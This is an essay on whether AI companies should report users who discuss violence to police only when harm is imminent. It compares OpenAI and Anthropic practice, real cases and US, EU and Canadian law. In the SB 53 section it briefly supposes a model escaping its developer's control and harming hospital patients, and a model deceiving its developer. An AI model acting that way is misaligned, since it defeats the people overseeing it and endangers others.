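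About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on local reporting, says that an automated system flagged her messages, a human reviewer read them, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and told the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff says she told investigators that she had been using Claude as a diary.

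Neither account mentions imminence as a condition. In the San Francisco case, more than three and a half days passed between the message and the call to the police. That is slow if Anthropic thought an attack could come at any moment, though perhaps nobody read the message until Monday. A spokesperson said the process had worked "as intended".

These cases don't show how Anthropic would handle slow-building harm. Both users named a target and said they had a gun, so almost any referral rule would have covered them if reviewers took the threats seriously. In the San Francisco case, the company was also reporting a threat to its own staff, which most organizations would report to the police whatever their privacy policy. A case in which a user asked about crowds and exits for two months without ever stating any intention would reveal more.

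Brinsa makes the fair objection that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. OpenAI's published rule is narrower than Anthropic's, but outsiders can at least argue with it.

### What other developers publish

Google and Meta had rules for emergencies long before they had chatbots. Google's policy on government requests lets the company give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm, with examples such as school shootings and bomb threats. The policy does not use the word "imminent".

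Meta has two thresholds. Under its rules for Facebook and Instagram, it works with the police when there is "a genuine risk of physical harm". Its emergency disclosure policy refers to an "imminent risk of serious physical injury or death". It is unclear which would apply to a private conversation with Meta's chatbot, because the company wrote both mainly for conversations between people.

In *AI Accomplices?*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, on 23 November 2026, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno studied this kind of gap by examining what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. Studying websites is the right way to find out what users can know about the rules, but it can't establish whether a company has a precise threshold that it keeps private.

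Meta is an especially awkward case because it has released versions of its Llama models for anyone to download. When someone runs one of these models on their own computer, Meta never sees the conversation, so it cannot ban the user or refer them to the police under any threshold. The only remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which users can often remove by retraining it.

ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. They asked the companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms, refer "serious threats" to the police or mental health crisis teams, and each publish their firearm safety policies in one place. According to the article, OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert the police about users who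 indicate a plan to harm others. This is compatible with OpenAI's April statement, because a company can describe its usual practice without committing to it.

### Telling relatives and reporting child abuse

OpenAI alerts people other than the police on much weaker grounds. According to OpenAI, an adult can name a "trusted contact", whom the company may alert if the user talks about self-harm in a way that "indicates a serious safety concern". The company may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if there are possible signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also alerted these parents if it closes the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

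None of these alerts requires the company to conclude that harm is imminent. The last one matters most for cases like Tumbler Ridge because a ban triggers it. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI closed her account. If she was 17, the alert had existed, and her mother had linked their accounts, her mother could have learned of the ban eight months before the attack. That is a lot to assume, particularly the linked account. Some parents would also not know what to do with such a warning.

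Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of outside reporting without an imminence condition. OpenAI reports any it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which OpenAI says reviews the reports and sends them to the police. Federal law requires providers to report apparent offences of this kind once they know of them. It also permits them to report when such an offence "may be planned or imminent", so evidence of planning is enough.

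OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of police referrals OpenAI announced for the third quarter. One user or one image can lead to several reports, so the number of people is smaller. The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments over those six months, but in those cases the authorities contacted OpenAI.

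The comparison shows that a company can report to outsiders on a large scale when the law is clear and a specialist body sorts the reports. Reporting threats of violence might not work the same way, because somebody has to predict from a conversation what the user will do. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can often recognize a known one.

### American laws on AI incidents

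California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American AI law that uses the word "imminent", which it uses to set a reporting deadline. Developers of the most advanced models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

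Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and interferes with a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies. If other patients are still in danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can help. If engineers have already shut the model down and nobody else is at risk, the developer has 15 days to tell the state. The developer has to report the incident in either case, but imminence affects how soon and to whom, much as it does for professional threat assessors.

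The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply to most people who plan an attack with a chatbot, even if the attack were an hour away. A critical safety incident covers four situations:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
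- a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition would normally exclude a shooting in which a gunman killed sixty people using a chatbot's tactical advice, as well as everything OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar.

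New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, whether or not further harm is imminent. Because this general deadline is so short, it matters less whether a danger is classed as imminent.

Changing the deadlines in these laws therefore would not get AI companies to report dangerous users earlier, as some critics want. Critics would need to change what counts as an incident or add a separate duty about users. California and New York wrote these rules mainly for disasters in which the model itself is the problem.

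### European laws

The European Union has rules much closer to a duty to warn, and two of them treat timing very differently. Under Article 14(5) of its 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a company that hosts material from users must promptly inform the police when it learns of "terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life". This is a full imminence threshold, but it doesn't apply to removal. A host must take terrorist content down within one hour of an authority's order, even if the content is an old manifesto and nobody is planning an attack.

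A year later the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which covers a much wider range of crimes and leaves out imminence. Article 18 applies when a hosting service learns of something that makes it suspect a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person, whether the crime has already happened, is happening now or is "likely to take place". The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

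Suppose the man who decides in January to attack a reunion dinner in October posts his plan on a forum, along with a text that calls on others to commit terrorism. Article 14(5) probably does not require a report until much nearer the dinner, because the threat to life is not yet imminent in the ordinary sense. But Article 18 requires one in January if the forum's staff read the post and suspect that he is likely to go through with it.

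It is less clear whether either rule covers a private conversation with a chatbot. The terrorist-content regulation covers only services that spread users' material to the public, so an ordinary chat falls outside it. The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Chatbot companies store their users' messages, but people mostly write them to get an answer rather than to have them stored. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services.

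If a court held that Article 18 covers chats, OpenAI's imminence condition would be too strict for Europe. The company would have to report a likely killing even if it didn't expect the killing until next year, and its referral criteria could not excuse a delay. But Article 18 applies only once the company becomes aware of the information, and the Act forbids governments from imposing general monitoring. A company that reads fewer conversations would therefore have less to report, which is also a problem with extending *Tarasoff* to chatbots.

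The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that has directly or indirectly led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report one, but only ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

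Since the harm must already have happened, a plan is not reportable at any stage. After a shooting, a regulator might argue that a chatbot's advice had "indirectly" led to the deaths. The resulting report could help prevent another attack by showing which safeguards failed, but it would come too late to help the victims.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require companies to publish any criteria they use for telling the police about a user. This would not by itself make the criteria stricter or looser, and a company could keep an imminence condition as long as it published it. But OpenAI did not publish its imminence condition until August 2025, after it had applied some version of it to Van Rootselaar, and Anthropic still has no comparable text.

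One drawback of publishing a referral policy is that users who know the company looks for dates and targets can leave them out. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by no longer requiring that a user mention them before it makes a referral. Few of the people who talk to a chatbot about violence would probably study the referral policy first.

The bill also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to suspect". In Canadian criminal law, this standard requires a reasonable possibility based on facts, rather than a probability, and is less strict than "reasonable grounds to believe". Both standards set how sure someone must be, but leave open how soon the harm must be expected. A rule could require reasonable grounds to suspect that a user will attack someone tomorrow or that he will attack someone eventually, and the evidence could be equally strong in either case.

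Another duty in the bill concerns interrupting conversations when a user is in crisis. Like a refusal, an interruption happens inside the chat, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a call to the police.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### The rules compared

Every rule in the table that requires imminence involves reporting to the police or another public authority that can respond to an emergency. However, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act and Anthropic's privacy policy allow or require reports to the police even when harm is not imminent.

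| Rule | Response triggered | Exact threshold | Is imminence required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, training of ChatGPT | Refusal | The answer "could meaningfully enable violence" | No |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Ban | A sufficiently serious breach of the policies | No |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Possible referral to the police | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Yes |
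| OpenAI, April 2026 | Referral to the police | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Yes, but the user need not mention timing |
| OpenAI, trusted contact | Alert to a person the user has chosen | Talk of self-harm that "indicates a serious safety concern" | No |
| Anthropic, privacy policy | Possible disclosure, including to the police | Disclosure is necessary to protect someone's health or safety | No |
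| US law on child sexual abuse material | Report to NCMEC | The provider knows of an apparent offence | No |
| California's SB 53, general rule | Report to the state within 15 days | A critical safety incident | No |
| California's SB 53, urgent rule | Report to the police or another authority within 24 hours | The incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report to the state within 72 hours | A critical safety incident | No |
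| EU terrorist-content regulation, Article 14(5) | Prompt report to the police | "Terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life" | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Prompt report to the police or judicial authorities | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety that has happened, is happening or is "likely to take place" | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Report to a regulator | An incident that has led to death or other serious harm | No |
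| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Publication of referral criteria | The company has criteria for telling the police | No, though the company's own criteria may require it |

The table leaves out capability thresholds, which appear in the safety frameworks of the leading AI developers. These thresholds apply to models, not users, and do not require harm to be imminent. A developer has to add safeguards when its tests suggest that a model could, for example, give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, even if the developer knows of nobody trying to make one.

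## The argument that imminence comes too late

Since refusals and bans don't depend on imminence, the complaint that imminence comes too late is mostly about referrals to the police. It rests on five premises:

1. Some serious harms take months to prepare.
2. An AI company sees signs of the preparation early.
3. The company often stops seeing them before the harm is near, because it bans the user or the user goes elsewhere.
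4. Acting early can prevent the harm.
5. Acting early costs less than it saves.

The conclusion is that a referral rule that waits for imminence will miss preventable harms, and that companies should loosen it.

If premises 1 to 4 are all true of the same case, they show that the rule misses preventable harms. They don't show this if one attacker plans for months and a different one leaves early signs in a chat. Premise 5 matters for whether companies should loosen the rule, and it depends largely on what happens to the harmless people they would report under a looser rule.

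### How well the premises hold up

The Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school spent months using ChatGPT to prepare. Mother Jones reports nearly four months, while The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, which relies on extremism researchers, reports over six. FBI research on active shooters also suggests that planning often takes at least a week.

However, chatbots may be making preparation faster. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that people can now put together a plan they could never have made alone, "in just a few minutes". This doesn't refute Premise 1, which is only about some harms. Someone with a plan also still has to get a weapon and decide to act. But if someone conceives an attack and carries it out in one afternoon, an earlier referral rule won't help, and the chatbot would have to refuse to help with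 the planning.

There were early signs at Tumbler Ridge. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's conversations several times in June 2025. In a March lawsuit, the family of a 12-year-old girl whom the attacker critically injured alleged that OpenAI knew of "long-range planning" for a mass killing, The New Republic reports. OpenAI could accept that allegation and still say it followed its own rule, because long-range planning does not make an attack imminent.

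The main objection to Premise 2 is that many messages look like warnings only after an attack. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, and plenty of harmless people write about shootings. But at Tumbler Ridge, human reviewers had picked out this account before anything happened. Outsiders don't know how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month. The signs were strong evidence if there were three such accounts, but much weaker if there were three thousand.

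The published cases offer less support than one might expect for premise 3, that the company loses sight of the user. The accused Florida State University gunman and Van Rootselaar both reportedly used ChatGPT on the days of the attacks. But these cases are a biased sample, since reporters learned about them largely from chat logs. If an attacker stopped using ChatGPT months before killing people, reporters would find much less to write about in the logs.

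The company also has some control over whether it can keep monitoring a user. OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to end chats in which a user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Neither step requires harm to be imminent. A user who returns after a pause keeps the same account, so reviewers can compare new messages with old ones. But a pause may drive some users to another service.

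The best evidence for Premise 4, that acting early can prevent harm, comes from two referrals OpenAI made. In March, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him and police arrested him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

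The other is the Brazilian farmer who allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that police arrested him on 19 June, three days after a unit of Brazil's justice ministry passed the case to the state police. The police believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances on his property. He denies intending to harm his son.

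These cases suggest that a referral can work, though nobody knows whether either man would have killed anyone. They are weaker evidence for acting months ahead, because both alleged plans had a deadline and an imminence threshold could have allowed both referrals in time.

Police may also be able to do less when they hear about a threat early. Brazilian law usually treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged the farmer, and he had left custody because of delays in the investigation. At Tumbler Ridge the police already knew the attacker, and the mall reportedly named in her first account was not the place she attacked. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that in many cases police received a report and did not react appropriately.

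But police can sometimes prevent an attack without arresting anyone or even knowing the right target. Officers who wanted to ask Van Rootselaar about the mall would have gone to the house where she later killed her mother and half-brother. They could have asked about guns, spoken to her mother and told her doctors. It is unclear whether any of that would have stopped her, but being wrong about the mall would not have mattered much.

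### When a rule fires in time

Whether a rule fires early enough depends on four quantities. Let *T* be the time of the harm and *v* the time at which the company loses sight of the user. Let *d* be the lead time that prevention needs, and let the rule fire *w* before the harm. The rule can help only if:

- *T* − *w* < *v*, so that it fires while the company can still see the user
- *w* ≥ *d*, so that there is enough time left to act

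For example, suppose an attack will happen on day 100, the user's last message comes on day 80, and prevention takes five days. A rule that fires seven days before the attack would leave enough time, but it would fire on day 93, after the messages have stopped. A rule that fires 21 days before would fire on day 79 and could work. If the user instead kept writing until day 99, the seven-day rule would be fine, but a three-day rule would still fire too late.

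So *w* has to be longer than the silence before the attack and at least as long as the lead time. A faster police response shortens the lead time but doesn't help if the user has already gone silent.

The lead time also includes more than police work. In the Brazilian case, someone at OpenAI had to read the messages, and the report then went through the FBI and the justice ministry. The state police needed three days after that. The Florida State gunman asked his last question minutes before he fired, so no realistic lead time would have been short enough.

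In practice, a reviewer has to guess *T* in advance, and there may never be an attack. If the reviewer expects an attack on day 110 and it comes on day 100, a rule set to fire two weeks before the expected date fires on day 96, only four days before the attack. A company that wants a week's warning should therefore set its rule to fire well over a week before the expected date.

### Applying the conditions to Tumbler Ridge

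OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025, and the attack came on 10 February 2026. If OpenAI could see only that account, it got no further evidence about her in the 225 to 254 days between the ban and the attack, depending on the date of the ban. To help, a referral rule would have had to apply more than seven months before the attack. Hardly anyone would call an attack that far off imminent, so on these facts the argument is right about the referral rule.

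The second account complicates this. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) relays Follman's reporting that her last exchanges with ChatGPT were on the day of the attack, when she asked about the timing of school shootings. She had also used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. So OpenAI's servers held messages she sent up to the day of the attack, including some that connected the two accounts.

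*v* therefore has two possible values. For the reviewers it was June 2025, as far as anyone knows, because they found the second account only after the attack. For the servers it was the day of the attack. Follman has asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, but the company has not answered.

If OpenAI had found the account in, say, December, even a strict imminence threshold might have worked, provided the messages showed that an attack was near while there was still time to act. Her questions on the last day probably came too late, and it is unclear what she wrote about timing in the weeks before.

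The second account makes Tumbler Ridge partly a failure of detection, but it does little to defend the referral rule. If OpenAI's ban had worked, the company would have had no later messages to judge. A company that gets better at enforcing bans has even more reason to decide whether to refer a user when it imposes the ban. On the last-chance reading of "imminent", the threshold may be met at that point, even if the attack is far off.

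### Why waiting can be better

There is still a good case for waiting when the company can keep watching, because evidence usually improves with time. A man who is angry at his employer in January may have bought a rifle by May, or he may have found another job. Most people who write about killing someone probably never try to, either because they never meant it or they change their minds. If the company waits, many of these people will drop the subject without ever having to explain themselves to the police.

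The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which dealt with decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. If you can't undo a decision and expect to learn more later, keeping your options open has value. A company can't take back a call to the police, which is a reason to wait. But nobody can undo a murder either, and a company that has lost track of the user can't refer them later on better evidence.

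Suppose reviewers are worried about 1,000 users. Ten will each carry out an attack in six months unless someone intervenes, and the other 990 never will. Referrals stop half of the attackers they reach, and the reviewers consider 500 wrongful referrals as bad as one attack. If they wait three months, 900 of the harmless users will have dropped the subject, while the ten attackers and the other 90 harmless users will still look worrying, if the company can see them.

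| Policy | Expected attacks | Wrongful referrals | Total loss, measured in attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refer nobody | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Refer all 1,000 now | 5 | 990 | 6.98 |
| Wait three months, with everyone still visible | 5 | 90 | 5.18 |
| Wait three months, with only a fifth still visible | 9 | 18 | 9.04 |
| Wait three months, with everyone still visible, but referrals now stop only one attacker in ten | 9 | 90 | 9.18 |

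Waiting is the best policy if everyone stays visible and a later referral works as well as an early one, because it prevents just as many attacks and spares 900 harmless people. But if only a fifth stay visible, the company can refer only two of the ten attackers and will stop one of them on average. With these numbers, waiting beats acting now only if more than about 63% of the users stay visible. If they all do, a late referral must stop about a third of the attackers for waiting to beat acting now.

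The result depends on how harmful wrongful referrals are. If 100 of them were as bad as one attack, referring everyone now would do as much harm as 14.9 attacks, which is worse than referring nobody. Waiting would do as much harm as 5.9 attacks if everyone stayed visible.

The example also makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that people who drop the subject are harmless. A user who has given up on violence looks the same to reviewers as one who has moved to another chatbot, so some real attackers would be among the 900 they stopped worrying about.

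Since a ban would hide most of the later evidence, a company that wants to wait could keep each account open, have the model refuse anything dangerous, and have a reviewer check the account weekly. That would be uncomfortable, since the company would knowingly serve someone who might be planning a murder. If it isn't willing to do that, it should probably decide whether to make a referral before it closes the account.

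### Imminence as a stand-in for likelihood and necessity

Another defence is that imminence matters mainly as evidence of likelihood and necessity. An imminent attack is usually more likely to happen, and it leaves fewer alternatives to drastic action. Since both are hard to judge directly, it may be safer to have reviewers ask how soon the attack would come.

Richard Rosen argued in *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers* (1993) that imminence matters in self-defence law only as a way of establishing that force is necessary, and that necessity should prevail when the two conflict.

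Rosen's view helps critics of a strict threshold more than its defenders. If imminence is only a stand-in, a company should be willing to set it aside when it is obviously a bad guide. It seems to be a bad guide when a ban will hide a credible attacker from view.

The defenders' best reply is that individual exceptions can make a rule worse overall. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why following a rule can be sensible even where it gives the wrong answer. Some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than some 40-year-olds, but officials who tried to assess each voter's wisdom would make many mistakes and might abuse the power. A minimum voting age is crude, but it avoids both problems.

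A threshold works for voting because age is easy to check, but the date of an attack usually isn't. There is little evidence that clinicians can tell which patients are in danger within days, and a user may never mention a date at all. When a user names one, imminence can be a fairly good stand-in. Otherwise, reviewers may be replacing one difficult judgement with an equally difficult one.

The worry about abuse is more serious. If "might attack someone eventually" is enough for a referral, a company could report many angry people, and governments could press it to report their critics. But the rule could limit such abuse without an imminence threshold, for example by requiring evidence that the user has taken a concrete step towards violence.

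Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, a philosopher of law, disagrees that imminence is only a stand-in. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), she argued that it also marks the point at which a threat becomes aggression, which is what gives the defender a right to use force. Before then, the other person may be planning an attack but can still choose not to carry it out. If you kill him in January for an attack he intends in October, you take that choice away.

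I think this is a strong argument against killing someone early, but a much weaker one against a referral that leads to a conversation. A man who talks to a police officer in January can still decide not to attack anyone, and the conversation may help him decide.

But a company can't guarantee that the police will stop at a conversation. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The police and courts are responsible for their own, higher standards for arrest and detention, but a company should consider how well they apply them before it sends them a name. A company can reasonably refer someone on earlier and weaker evidence to a team that will send a trained assessor than to a police force that is likely to make an arrest.

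## What earlier reporting would cost

Attacks are so rare that almost nobody who alarms a chatbot company will ever commit one. A company that reports people earlier, on weaker evidence, will report more harmless people. How many more depends on a few numbers that nobody outside the companies knows.

### Counting the false alarms

A false alarm is a flag or referral concerning a person who would never have caused the harm. The inputs to this example are all assumptions:

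- A chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1 in 10 million of them (120 people) will carry out an attack within a year.
- An automated detector flags 99% of the future attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.
- Human reviewers refer 90% of the attackers they see and 1% of the harmless people.

The detector flags about 119 attackers and 120,000 harmless people. After review, the company refers about 107 attackers and 1,200 harmless people to the police, so about one referral in twelve concerns an attacker.

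The base rate is plausible for mass shootings in the United States. The FBI counted 48 active shooter incidents there in 2023 and 24 in 2024, or about one for every 7 million people in the first year and one for every 14 million in the second. The accuracy figures are much more optimistic, because even real attackers can write ambiguous messages. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes what Matthew Livelsberger asked ChatGPT five days before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He wanted to know how much Tannerite, an explosive sold for target practice, he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off, and many hobbyists could ask the same questions.

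The table changes the base rate, then the accuracy, and adds an imminence condition to each version. It assumes that, among the people reviewers would otherwise refer, 30% of the attackers and 10% of the harmless people seem close to attacking while the company can still see them. In the less accurate version, the detector catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users, and reviewers refer 70% of those attackers and 5% of those harmless people.

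| Case | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that concern an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | 107 | 1,200 | 8% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 million | 11 | 1,200 | 0.9% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1 million | 1,069 | 1,200 | 47% |
| Original, with an imminence condition | 32 | 120 | 21% |
| Less accurate detector and reviewers | 67 | 60,000 | 0.1% |
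| Less accurate, with an imminence condition | 20 | 6,000 | 0.3% |

The base rate depends partly on which harms the rule covers. Mass shootings are extremely rare, but killings of partners and relatives are much more common, so a rule that covers these killings would find more real attackers among the people it flags. It might also flag more people who pose no threat, since many people say furious things about a former partner.

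An imminence condition reduces false alarms but misses more attackers. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 1,000 worrying users, that referrals stop half of the attackers they reach and that 500 wrongful referrals are as bad as one attack. Under the original assumptions, the condition allows about 37 more attacks and spares 1,080 harmless people from referral, which is as good as preventing about two attacks, so it does more harm than good. With the less accurate detector and reviewers, it allows about 24 more attacks but spares 54,000 people, which is as good as preventing 108 attacks and far outweighs the harm.

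No AI company appears to have published the error rates that would settle this. OpenAI, whose rule requires imminence, made 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. That rate falls between the totals of 152 and 6,020 in the two rows with an imminence condition, although OpenAI's referrals cover more than mass attacks.

The condition may also be worse at separating dangerous people from harmless ones than the table assumes. Angry people often threaten to kill someone tonight, and a careful planner may never mention a date. If 30% of the harmless people also seemed close to attacking, the condition would do no better than discarding 70% of referrals at random.

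The table counts each user once, but a company scans conversations continuously. If the detector wrongly flagged different people each week, the original 1,200 wrongful referrals would become 62,400 over a year. The same people would probably set off the detector repeatedly, so the actual total would be lower.

### Police at the door

One reason OpenAI has given for its high reporting threshold is that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, which was looking for clients among the victims' families, asks whether OpenAI's policies also accounted for the risk of not reporting.

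OpenAI also had a commercial reason for silence. Tim Marple, a former member of its investigations team, told the *New York Times* that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its product. That motive does not rule out a good reason for the same policy.

Contact with police can lead to worse harm than distress. In the *Washington Post*'s database of people shot dead by American police since 2015, about one in five had a known mental illness. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who became convinced that someone had "killed" his chatbot companion. He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and police shot him. No AI company had reported him, and the police were responding to actual violence, so the case is little evidence of how often a referral would end in a shooting. It does show how dangerous an encounter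 with armed officers can be for someone in that state.

American police kill roughly 1,000 people a year, out of about 50 million who have contact with them, or around 1 in 50,000. A visit to someone whom a company has reported as a possible mass killer is presumably more dangerous than a traffic stop. If it were a hundred times as dangerous, one visit in 500 would end in a death. The 1,200 wrongful referrals would then lead to two or three deaths, and the 60,000 would lead to 120, the same as the number of attackers in the example. The multiplier is a guess, and most users live in countries where the police kill far fewer people. Still, with an inaccurate detector, a referral rule could plausibly lead to the deaths of a substantial number of innocent people.

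The law-journal article *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which argues for a mandatory reporting law, acknowledges that police visits may startle people and can escalate. It proposes that experts screen the messages first. That would help, but an expert who sees only the messages cannot know whether the user is psychotic or has a gun nearby. Officers can find out some of this before a visit, so how the local police prepare matters at least as much as the company's screening.

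### What people stop telling a chatbot

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people increasingly use chatbots to think through difficult emotions in private, and that they may stop if they believe anything they write could lead to a police report. Some users, like the woman in Florida who used Claude as a diary before Anthropic reported her, do not realize that other people can read what they write, but more of them find out with each publicized arrest.

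No published study appears to have measured this effect for chatbots, but there is evidence from other settings. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the method, even though reading about terrorism is legal and nobody had announced a punishment for it.

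Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. Other events in mid-2013 could explain part of the drop in both studies, and neither study shows how long people stayed cautious.

The closest evidence comes from therapy. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. The study included only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. But most of them feared that someone in authority would act on what they said, and a lower referral threshold would make such action more likely.

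Many users won't know that OpenAI does not refer people to the police if they are a danger only to themselves, and some people have both suicidal and violent thoughts. If they say nothing for fear of being reported, the chatbot cannot calm them down or suggest a helpline.

If users became less candid, the company would also miss some attackers, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit of reporting earlier. In the original example, the company refers 107 attackers without an imminence condition and 32 with one. About 70% of the attackers would have to stop confiding in the chatbot before the looser rule caught fewer than the stricter one. The larger loss would probably fall on harmless people who wanted to talk to someone.

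### What other reporting duties produced

Reports can multiply quickly, as they have under the duty to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the American clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597. More users, new image features and better detection could all have contributed to the increase.

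Many such reports turn out not to concern a crime. Ireland's police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Officers confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and found that 471 (11%) were not abuse material. The police kept data on people they had cleared. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 such reports in 2024 and judged that nearly half were not criminal under German law.

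A mistaken report can do serious harm even when the police handle it well. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account that held his emails, contacts and family photographs.

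From February 2022, a German law required large social networks to report certain illegal posts, including death threats, to the federal police with the user's IP address, even if no harm was imminent. The government expected about 250,000 reports and 150,000 criminal cases a year. Within a month, a court in Cologne had suspended the duty for Google and Meta because it conflicted with EU rules on which country may regulate a company. So nobody found out whether the police could handle that many reports.

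Marple wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be connected to a crime. American banks, money-transfer firms, casinos and other businesses with the same duty filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, since the group wants lighter rules and investigators can use an old report without contacting the bank. Still, companies will tend to report too much if they can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily.

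Mike German, the former FBI agent, told the *New York Times* that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". BetaKit quotes the sociologist Mike Zajko as saying that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what passes through services like ChatGPT. If 900 of every 901 referrals are false, as in the less accurate case, officers will lose hours to them and will also learn to dismiss referrals, so the real one may get only a quick phone call.

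A specialist body could sort the reports before they reach the police, as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with reports from banks. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the body would still be working from fragments of conversation and would know little about the person's life. How much it knows would depend partly on how it is designed. With legal access to police and health records, it could learn much more about a user than OpenAI can, but that access would raise its own privacy problems.

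### Uneven errors and dangerous police

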